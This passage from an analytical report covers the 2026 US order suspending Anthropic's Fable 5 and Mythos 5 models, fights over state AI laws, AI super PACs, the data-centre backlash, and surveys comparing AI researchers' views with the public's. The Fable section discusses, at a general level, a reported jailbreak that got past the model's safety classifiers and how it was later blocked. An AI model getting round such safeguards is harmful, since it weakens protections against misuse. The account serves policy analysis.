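Both sides' accounts imply that officials asked Anthropic to take the models down and that Anthropic left them up until it received a legal order. Anthropic could hardly have made a fix in 90 minutes, since its eventual fix took about two weeks. Its choice that afternoon was therefore whether to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of a threat that, by Anthropic's account, nobody had described.

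### Anthropic's technical rebuttal

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, is mostly a technical argument. The company had reviewed the report it believed lay behind the order. It found that Fable had identified a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It warned that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It concluded, "We believe this is a misunderstanding," the same word Apple's managers had used about their critics in 2021.

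The technical argument holds up well. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. The researchers had asked Fable the sort of questions that people defending software ask every day. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw.

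Evidence that a weaker model could find the same flaws did not persuade the officials, because they were worried about the model behind Fable's safeguards. If Fable was Mythos with safeguards added, any way around them was alarming, whatever people had used it for so far. Sacks wrote that Anthropic had to patch a vulnerability "big or small". An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

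Anthropic also had an answer to that worry, but did not explain it fully until June 30. Its classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, to create a margin of safety. In its view, Amazon's technique had gotten past the classifiers within that margin, without getting near the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. Officials might not have accepted this explanation on June 12 either, but it would at least have addressed their objection.

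Anthropic had also judged the safeguards largely by whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, which was a sensible test of how much harm an attacker could do but not the measure officials used. An official who would be held responsible for whatever went wrong could care more about a single confirmed bypass than about a thousand hours of testing that found no universal jailbreak.

### "Just say yes"

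Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, argued that the company had needlessly made an enemy of the White House more than once. He wrote that data and expert testimony would not sway White House officials, even if the evidence completely supported Anthropic. "If they ask you to reassess your guardrails, just say yes!" he advised.

Remarks by people on the government's side support him. One told Axios that Anthropic's first position had been "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". Another blamed a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source familiar with the administration's thinking thought a change of attitude might be the remedy, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Anthropic's evidence also came through an outside expert it had enlisted,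 whom officials distrusted as a "radical Democrat".

All of these people were explaining a drastic decision and had reason to blame the company. Their explanation also fits poorly with the Post's report. If the National Security Agency wanted export controls before Amazon found anything, a more deferential reply on June 12 might have changed little. Anthropic had already complied at least once, by cutting off the Korean firm, and that did not restore trust.

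In his letter, Lutnick named the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might get hold of the models. Anthropic was rebutting a claim about a jailbreak, apparently without knowing how much weight officials gave to China. A company can misread officials because they have not told it what they think, not only because it is tone-deaf.

Agreeing would also have had a downside. The bypass exposed work that software defenders do routinely, so a company that withdrew its product over it would have had little reason to refuse the next time.

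### Did the warnings backfire?

Uren also advised Anthropic to stop talking about how dangerous its models are. Several people argued that week that the company's warnings had supplied the case for the order.

1. Anthropic had told the world that Mythos was too dangerous to release.
2. It had also said that Fable was the same model with safeguards added.
3. It had conceded that no safeguard was perfect.
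4. Amazon then showed that Fable's safeguards had a gap, so by Anthropic's own reasoning the public had access to something dangerous.

Sacks made roughly this argument, adding that Anthropic had itself lobbied to have Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* lists public statements he could draw on. In January, Amodei published a long essay on AI as a "serious civilisational challenge". On June 5, four days before releasing Fable, Anthropic called for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. The day after the release, Amodei complained that policy was moving very slowly while AI moved at a "lightning pace".

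The last step is weak because the first three statements could all be true and a narrow jailbreak could still do no harm. Anthropic had said in advance that narrow jailbreaks would be found. Officials adopted its description of the danger but ignored its distinction between kinds of jailbreak. A company cannot control which parts of its warnings other people will use, and Anthropic seems not to have expected this.

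It is harder to show that the warnings caused the order. Bessent had been leading the response to Mythos because he feared attacks on the financial system, and he could have learned about the model's abilities from security agencies or any of the dozens of companies testing it. Silence would probably not have kept them secret. OpenAI had trouble with the government too, and had complained that official reviews of its own model were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

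Anthropic may also have been right to be candid, even if candor hurt the company. It believed its model could do serious damage if misused, and governments, customers and the companies that run vulnerable software had reason to know. The California officials who punished Cruise in 2023 had told the company that it had a duty to volunteer bad news. A developer that followed Uren's advice and kept quiet would risk the same charge once somebody else discovered the danger.

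A harder criticism to answer is that Anthropic issued the warnings and sold the product anyway. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing eight days before the launch, which gave it a strong commercial reason to release Fable. Anthropic's defense is that the two versions differed in their safeguards, so much depended on whether officials trusted those safeguards.

### An improvised order

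The process drew objections from people with no particular sympathy for Anthropic. The Spectator Australia's *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (2026) is by a self-described China hawk who takes the danger of these models seriously. It objects that controls on weapons technology normally rely on published lists and criteria that a company can read and challenge, and that Anthropic had neither. The order also treated an engineer in Berlin the same as one in Beijing.

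Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a license for some export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that such letters are fairly common in the semiconductor trade but that none had been this broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two problems. The first is that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users from specified countries but applied it to all foreigners. The second is that a chatbot user receives replies but never the model itself, so it is doubtful that anything has been exported. The Commerce Department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

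Lawyers disagreed about the order's legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock, who had questioned OpenAI's Pentagon contract, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground".

Criticism in Congress came from both parties. On June 18 four Members of Congress (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other models had the same abilities, who had tested them, and whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Competitors worried that they might be restricted next, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic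 Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports similar concern among their customers.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, gave the administration's fullest on-the-record defense in July. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and reflected the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one. When a congressman asked how the government could make companies cooperate with a voluntary testing scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools" at its disposal.

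The order was improvised and had no precedent, so no company could have predicted it. But Anthropic knew that this government had punished it in February for defying an ultimatum, and could have guessed that officials would react badly to a second refusal. It seems to have believed, wrongly but perhaps reasonably, that good test results and prior consultation would protect it.

### How the models came back

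Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On June 18 an Anthropic executive told reporters in Seoul that the company was "very confident" the models would return in the coming days; Fable returned almost two weeks later.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and he reserved the right to change the list at any time. On June 30 he dropped the license requirement for both models in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

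Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) repeated that the reported technique had exposed no dangerous ability. The company had nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. It added that the Commerce Department's own AI testing center considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Officials had reportedly been demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, but they accepted much less, while Anthropic blocked a technique it did not consider dangerous. This seems to support Uren's view, though two weeks of joint testing may also have reassured officials in a way that a blog post could not.

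Anthropic made several changes to how it deals with the government:

- It promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that they could run their own tests before a release.
- It undertook to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, and set up a team to monitor reports around the clock.
- It offered staff and computing power for joint research.
- With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak. The scale would take into account how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

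An agreed scale would at least have let the two sides argue about the same question on June 12. Anthropic also recruited Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, as its first chief global affairs officer.

Anthropic continued to issue warnings. In the post announcing Fable's return, it wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, and called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all leading developers.

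## The AI industry, data centers and state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic got its models back by satisfying a few officials in Washington. Over the same two years, the AI industry also needed the agreement of much larger groups, senators and voters, who mostly refused. Many AI companies and investors wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating AI, and developers wanted towns to accept data centers, the warehouse-like buildings full of computers that run AI models.

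No single company ran this campaign, and no internal forecast of how it would go is public. Outsiders can only infer its organizers' expectations from their spending and public statements, which are weaker evidence than Cruise's messages or Monsanto's polling memo.

### The Senate vote of July 2025

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into their budget bill. The ban's supporters wanted *federal preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law, because they thought companies could not follow fifty different sets of state rules. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal funding. Democrats said states would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of $42 billion in federal broadband grants.

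Much of Cruz's own party objected. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans thought their states already had valuable AI laws and feared losing the grants.

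One of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It would have cut the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. She then abandoned the deal and joined Democrats in proposing to delete the whole provision. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

The ban on state AI laws had a better chance than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted to delete it once the compromise had failed. But its supporters had misread much of their own side. They argued that state laws would slow the industry, while Republican governors saw that they would have to give up laws they enforced and get no federal rules in return. Even someone who wanted American AI companies to prosper could object to that.

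### Later attempts at preemption

Supporters tried again in December 2025 to add the provision to the annual defense policy bill, but House Republican leaders left it out. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called this the White House's second major defeat of the year on the issue. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the administration then turned to measures that did not need a vote in Congress.

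| Date | Measure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | President Trump orders the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and makes states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money | No court ruling on state AI laws |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
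| July 1, 2026 | The FTC proposes a policy statement under which laws like Colorado's AI Act would give way where they conflict with federal regulation | Still a proposal |

EPIC, the group that had complained to the FTC about Google Buzz, argued each time that the administration had no power to override state law.

The pressure may have worked in Colorado. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's legislators may also have had reasons unrelated to the lawsuits.

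In Congress the proposals moved away from what the industry's lobbyists had wanted. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", in which the federal law sets a minimum. For example, if the federal rule required companies to report an accident within 15 days, a state could still demand a report within three. Companies would face both a national law and stricter state laws instead of a single rulebook.

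### The super PACs

A *super PAC* is an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest network of super PACs, launched with about $100 million in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote. It supports light regulation and one national set of rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A rival network, Public First, favors stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in 2026.

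Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, so Leading the Future defeated the candidate it opposed, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

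In the general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million in AI money. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First, in the opposing camp, could claim one victory in Colorado, where it had spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who lost his seat.

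These results are poor evidence about AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress, so most Republicans in close races lost regardless of who paid for their advertising. White's total for the competitive races also combines money from the AI and cryptocurrency industries. More than $64 million of the $74.7 million that went to the losing side was crypto money spent on one Senate race in Ohio.

White also explains why a super PAC's success rate can mislead. These committees often give small sums to candidates who are nearly certain to win, which rewards loyalty and raises the committee's success rate. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. A success rate earned this way is a poor proxy for public support because the candidates would have won anyway. Altman seems to have seen the problem before the votes came in, saying in October that AI money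 in politics was clearly not working, although his own company's president was one of the largest donors.

### Data centers become an election issue

In a May 2026 Gallup survey, 71 percent of Americans somewhat or strongly opposed a data center in their area, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*, which cites the survey, also reports figures from the tracking group Data Center Watch. In the first three months of the year, opposition had delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion, and the number of organized opposition groups had doubled to 833, in 49 states. Companies may still build many of the 75 projects, because the total includes those that were only delayed.

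The comparison with nuclear power is surprising if people judge a nearby facility only by its worst possible accident. One possible reason is that a power plant produces electricity while a data center uses it. Platformer lists other drawbacks for the neighborhood, including higher electricity bills, noise, and tax breaks that leave less money for public services. It also concedes that some early complaints, especially about water, were exaggerated.

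On August 19, *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive* (Isenstadt, 2026) revealed a private memo, headed "Ohio Data Center Risk", that the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had sent to leading AI companies. Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, had spent millions of dollars on ads calling the Republican senator, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". The committee warned that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians elsewhere "will not go near the next one". It told the companies to explain "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one".

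The companies had this memo more than two months before the election, so a bad result in November could hardly have surprised them. Isenstadt reported that AI chief executives shared the Republicans' alarm, and that technology companies were hurrying to organize media campaigns before opinion hardened. They knew that people disliked data centers, so if they were still misjudging the public by then, their mistake was to hope that publicity would change this.

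### The ballot results

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and took the restrictive side in 40. Ohio had 21 of them (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio towns banned all data centers, while Conneaut, Defiance and two others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Voters also sided against developers on all seven Illinois measures, though some were only advisory.

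Towns probably vote on data centers mainly where someone has proposed one or people fear one, so these 41 places are not representative of the country. Polls suggest that opposition extended beyond them. In an October survey by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers.

Candidates who attacked data centers also did well, but other issues were on the ballot too. Brown defeated Husted. Gil (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* that Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a pause on new data centers, became the first Democrat to win the Texas governorship since 1990, and that Georgia also elected a governor who wanted a pause. Both won in a strong year for their party.

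### OpenAI's National Community Compact

OpenAI announced a National Community Compact on November 5, two days after the vote, in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. The compact lists promises to the places where the company builds. The two most important promises concern secrecy and electricity.

| Subject | Earlier practice | The compact |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreements | Many developers had local officials sign agreements that kept construction details secret | OpenAI will not require officials to sign one as a condition of talks, but may still seek narrow protection for security information and trade secrets |
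| Electricity | In January 2026 OpenAI promised to pay for its own power and grid upgrades, so as not to raise local prices | OpenAI repeats the promise and offers financial assurances, so that other customers do not pay if it delays, shrinks or cancels a project |

The change on non-disclosure agreements was larger. A council member who has signed one may be unable to tell residents who wants to build or how much power the building will need. CBINEWS's *OpenAI给数据中心立规矩* (2026), an article in a Chinese trade publication, summarizes OpenAI's new promise in its headline as signing no such agreements, but the promise has an exception for trade secrets. The scope of that exception could be disputed, since a developer might consider its electricity contract a trade secret.

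Most of the electricity promise was not new. OpenAI's *Stargate Community*, a plan for its data center program, had already committed the company to "paying our own way on energy". The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026) dates that pledge to January, when Microsoft made a similar one and warned that local opposition could limit the growth of AI. "Being a good neighbor is not optional," OpenAI wrote at the time. Anthropic made its own pledge in February. All three companies knew about the opposition, and had offered to pay one of the main costs behind it, at least eight months before the election.

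OpenAI said it had been preparing the new pledges before the vote, according to *OpenAI says it will protect local resources* (Moon, 2026). Its earlier statements support this. In an August letter to Texas, OpenAI (2026) had promised accurate information about its use of power, water and public incentives. That month it also joined a project in Ohio and promised annual public reports and an "Ohio Community Compact" there. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, presented the national compact as an answer to the election, writing that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action". Both accounts can be true if the company had prepared the compact earlier and chose that week to publish it. On this evidence, the compact was only partly a reversal.

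The promises cover only future sites that OpenAI owns and operates, and other companies build some of the data centers it uses. In July, residents of Saline, Michigan, protested against a data center that the developer Related Digital was building for Oracle and OpenAI. The compact does not seem to apply to that site. OpenAI also asked lawmakers to require every developer to pay its own energy costs and to limit non-disclosure agreements. Such laws would cover sites like the one in Saline and would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

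### Doomers, bad explanations or a crisis of trust

Industry leaders gave different reasons for the public's hostility. Lehane blamed the press and "doomers", a dismissive name for people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Altman said in August and September 2026 that the industry had explained its benefits badly, a view Eric Schmidt shared. Amodei called the hostility a crisis of trust. These are all second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what other people think, so evidence from voters can support or contradict them.

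Lehane's explanation fits the data center votes worst. Someone persuaded by warnings of catastrophe would want limits on AI models, whereas the voters' stated concerns were mostly about the buildings and their costs. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a years-long fight by Black environmental organizers. The exaggerated claims about water give Lehane's explanation some support. But in his November 5 post, Lehane offered a different explanation, that data centers had become a proxy for worries about affordability, corporate power and communities losing control of their futures.

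Altman was right that the benefits are hard to see, but describing them better would not necessarily fix this. In a Financial Times article published around the end of June, he promised cures for diseases and unprecedented abundance. Platformer replied that AI was already causing problems, including for people far from any data center. Demand from AI companies had made memory chips scarce, and Apple had raised the prices of some laptops and tablets by as much as 25 percent. Many Americans also feared for their jobs. Promises about local power bills do not address either complaint.

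Unlike the other explanations, Amodei's accounts for why people who distrust a company discount what it tells them, including true statements about who pays for the electricity. Assurances from British regulators similarly reduced support for modified soy in Monsanto's focus groups. Developers had also given people a reason to distrust them by negotiating in secret. But the explanation is convenient for Amodei, because Anthropic, where he is chief executive, presents itself as the more responsible company.

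### Would better messaging have helped?

If the deficit model were right, people who understood data centers better would object to them less. That is likely for people whose main worry was an exaggerated claim about water, but much less likely for people who worry about money. Suppose a data center raises electricity bills by $10 a month for 40,000 households and creates 150 permanent jobs. Together the households would pay an extra $4.8 million a year, and at least 39,850 of them would get no job. Giving residents these figures would probably increase the opposition.

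Some voters also object to tax breaks for data centers because they understand who pays for them and think it unfair. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an opinion article, cites research that puts the projected cost of Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers at $3.3 billion. It quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, who said rural voters understood that the officials closing their schools "are also giving billions to data centers".

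The best argument for messaging is that many voters may never have heard that OpenAI and Microsoft promised in January to cover their energy costs. Some might have voted differently if they had known about the promise and believed it, though nobody seems to have tested this. Voters could also have heard the promise and reasonably doubted it, since a company can abandon a voluntary pledge. Congress offered little reassurance. In late September, the only step it could plausibly take before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

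The companies therefore needed a good answer before they could follow the Republican committee's advice to explain "who pays." OpenAI's compact changes who pays for electricity, and the company said it had also committed $80 million beyond its taxes to Effingham County, Georgia, including money for free school meals. Neither Gil nor CBINEWS lists any promise to give up tax breaks.

OpenAI now calls its data centers "compute campuses", arguing that regular equipment upgrades will create lasting work for skilled people and local suppliers. In *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (Sataua, 2026), brand strategist Allen Adamson said that "you can't rename your way out of a problem" and that a new name works best after the product has improved. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who campaigns for AI safeguards, expected the term to confuse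 residents at first and then change nothing, because they would still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood".

### Who ran the campaigns

Experienced political professionals ran these campaigns, so if they misjudged the public, lack of political experience cannot be the reason. Lehane had worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later directed public policy at Airbnb. Zac Moffatt, a Republican campaign strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, led Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress founded Public First. Cruz had been a senator for more than twelve years when his colleagues deleted his ban.

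The people behind Leading the Future may not have misjudged voters very much. Campaign staff work towards goals that their donors choose, and the group's largest donors were technology investors and an AI executive who wanted a single national rulebook. A strategist can accept that goal, doubt that voters share it, and put the money into safe seats. The donors may also have thought that a chance of a favorable law was worth tens of millions of dollars, even if they would probably fail.

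In an essay the day after the election, Lehane predicted that AI would be the main issue of the 2028 presidential race. He still urged candidates to help people gain control over their lives by using AI, instead of "shielding them" from it. Voters in some towns had just chosen that kind of shielding by banning data centers.

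## What AI researchers think, and what they think the public thinks

Chris Lehane, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei each had a theory about why Americans dislike AI, but three executives can't represent everyone who works on it. Researchers have asked thousands of AI specialists what they think of the technology, but much less often what they think the public thinks. Any claim that specialists misjudge the public depends on the answers to that second question.

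### The view gap

The main American comparison of public and expert views comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions between August and October 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

| Percentage who | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| expect AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56 | 17 |
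| feel more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| expect AI to benefit them personally | 76 | 24 |
| expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 39 | 64 |
| expect AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers | 62 | 33 |
| worry a lot about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70 | 66 |
| want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57 | 55 |
| fear too little government regulation more than too much | 56 | about 60 |

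The experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI in general, but the two groups agreed about regulation and misinformation. The experts were more pessimistic about truck drivers' prospects, so the public is not more fearful about everything.

Pew Research Center found its experts by listing speakers and authors from 21 conferences, which ranged from academic meetings on machine learning to trade shows. It emailed 7,933 people, and about 13 percent completed the survey. The results describe only the people who responded, and probably few of them trained models at companies like OpenAI or Anthropic.

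Public opinion has hardly changed since. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults and found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, while 9 percent were more excited than concerned. In August 2024, the figures were 51 and 11 percent.

A larger survey found a similar split between benefits and harms. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,260 AI researchers around the world who answered a University College London questionnaire in summer 2024. It compares their answers with a 2023 government survey of the British public. Among researchers, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the public. More than a third of the public, but fewer than 1 percent of researchers, thought AI could not improve people's lives at all.

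Researchers and the public chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while researchers' was less social contact. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the public's share.

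About 77 percent of respondents to the UCL survey worked in universities or research organizations, and the rest worked in industry or government. The team emailed almost 100,000 people who had written research papers, and fewer than one in twelve replied. The study also compares researchers from 92 countries with the public in Britain alone, although the British researchers answered much like the others.

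*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, November 2026) found AI practitioners more pessimistic. It compared 76 academics and industry professionals with 212 members of the public. In answers from 2025, 83 percent of the public and 46 percent of the practitioners thought AI's current effect on society was negative. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a site where people swap surveys, and most respondents were European. Because the samples were small and people chose to take part, the percentages cannot represent either group. Still, the public was more negative than the practitioners, as in the two larger surveys.

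Only one of these comparisons included staff at a leading AI lab. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US adults. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, surveyed that August. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations for 2030. Among staff, 91 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by then, compared with 39 percent of the public. On average, staff thought AI would be able to do 75 percent of their own work by then, while American workers said 28 percent.

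In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues concluded that the groups seemed to differ in their experiences of AI, not in their theories of the labor market. If so, Anthropic's staff have their own reasons to understand why people fear for their jobs. However, the survey covers only employees of one company who chose to answer. It also measured what people expected from AI more than whether they welcomed it.

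AI researchers may be more critical than the public on military matters. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, found that they had relatively little trust in the armed forces of the countries where they worked, whereas Americans rated the US military among the most trustworthy institutions. The UCL researchers were also much less keen on government funding for military AI than for health care or education. When OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract in 2026, its own researchers were among those likely to object, and many did.

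### Disagreeing with the public is not misreading it

Suppose two AI researchers both believe that AI will be good for the United States. One guesses that 20 percent of American adults agree, and the other guesses 50 percent. Pew found that 17 percent do, so only the second researcher has misread the public. Both hold a view that most of the public doesn't share, and a survey that asked only for their own opinions would not reveal the second researcher's error.

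AI companies could also have looked up the size of the gap. Pew published its comparison in April 2025, and Anthropic itself polled 51,993 Americans in November and December of that year. If, as Axios reported, lab executives were surprised in 2026 by how much people disliked AI, they either had not seen the polls or had not taken them seriously.

General polls would have been less help with the particular decisions that went wrong. A company could know from polls that half the country is worried about AI and still not foresee that some ChatGPT users will grieve for a discontinued model, or that a talent agency will withdraw all its clients from a video app. Those reactions came from small groups with specific reasons.

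### What researchers believe about the public

UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, concluded that researchers tend to hold a deficit model of the public. Similar proportions of researchers in universities, companies and the public sector agreed that most people do not understand AI's potential risks and that computer scientists are the best placed to understand them. Asked for their single greatest worry about AI, 5.4 percent named the public's poor understanding of it, more than the 3.4 percent who named an existential risk such as human extinction.

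Those answers are weaker evidence of the deficit model than they look. Most people may in fact not understand AI's risks. Researchers who believe this can also disagree about which way the public is wrong. One respondent complained that people fail to see that current AI is "not intelligent", which suggests that people are too impressed by it. Another thought that people either overhype AI or see it as evil. A researcher could hold either opinion and still expect a better-informed public to become more hostile.

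The item closest to the deficit model was that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and researchers in companies agreed with it more often than researchers elsewhere. Even this is an opinion about how worried people should be, and a researcher who holds it might still know how worried they are. The PABE study of GM crops went further by checking such beliefs against what the public said.

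The UCL report also found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning in decisions about how people use an existing technology rather than about what to research and build. This preference affects what researchers hear from the public, though it is not itself a misreading of public opinion. Many Europeans in the PABE focus groups asked why anyone needed genetically modified food. That is an upstream question, and a company that consults people only about use will hear it after the product is finished.

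Researchers do not put all the responsibility on users, though. Two thirds of them agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for those systems' effects. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Among those in industry, 43 percent wanted companies to get the creator's explicit permission, compared with 37 percent of the British public, many of whom had no opinion. In 2025, OpenAI let people use famous characters in Sora unless the owners objected. That policy did not obviously reflect what researchers in general thought fair, although the survey question was about training data, not finished videos. The results may also depend on who was asked and how the questions were worded. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 31 percent of practitioners would have let companies use copyrighted material without consent, compared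 with 4 percent of the public.

### Guessing each other's forecasts

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly what people believe about others' beliefs. It reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about whether AI systems could have subjective experience, such as seeing things or feeling pain from their own perspective.

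About half of the participants estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034. They then guessed the median (middle) answer among AI researchers and among the public. The table compares the actual medians with each group's typical guess.

| | AI researchers' answer | The public's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Actual median | 25% | 30% |
| What researchers typically guessed | 50% | 50% |
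| What the public typically guessed | 50% | 40% |

The researchers overestimated the public's figure by 20 points, and the public overestimated the researchers' figure by 25 points. The researchers also misjudged their own colleagues' figure by 25 points, while the public misjudged its own by only 10.

Other participants named the year by which the chance of conscious machines would reach 50 percent. Both groups' median answer was 2050, and both typically guessed their own group's answer correctly. But each group expected the other to name an earlier year. Researchers guessed that the public would say 2040, and the public guessed that researchers would say 2035.

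Researchers who expect the public to be gullible about chatbots might recognize that mistake, but the public made the same mistake about researchers. Some participants may also have answered 50 percent because they had no idea. Dreksler and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the errors came from how they asked the question or from real misconceptions about other people's beliefs. Only about 6 percent of the researchers who received the invitation took part.

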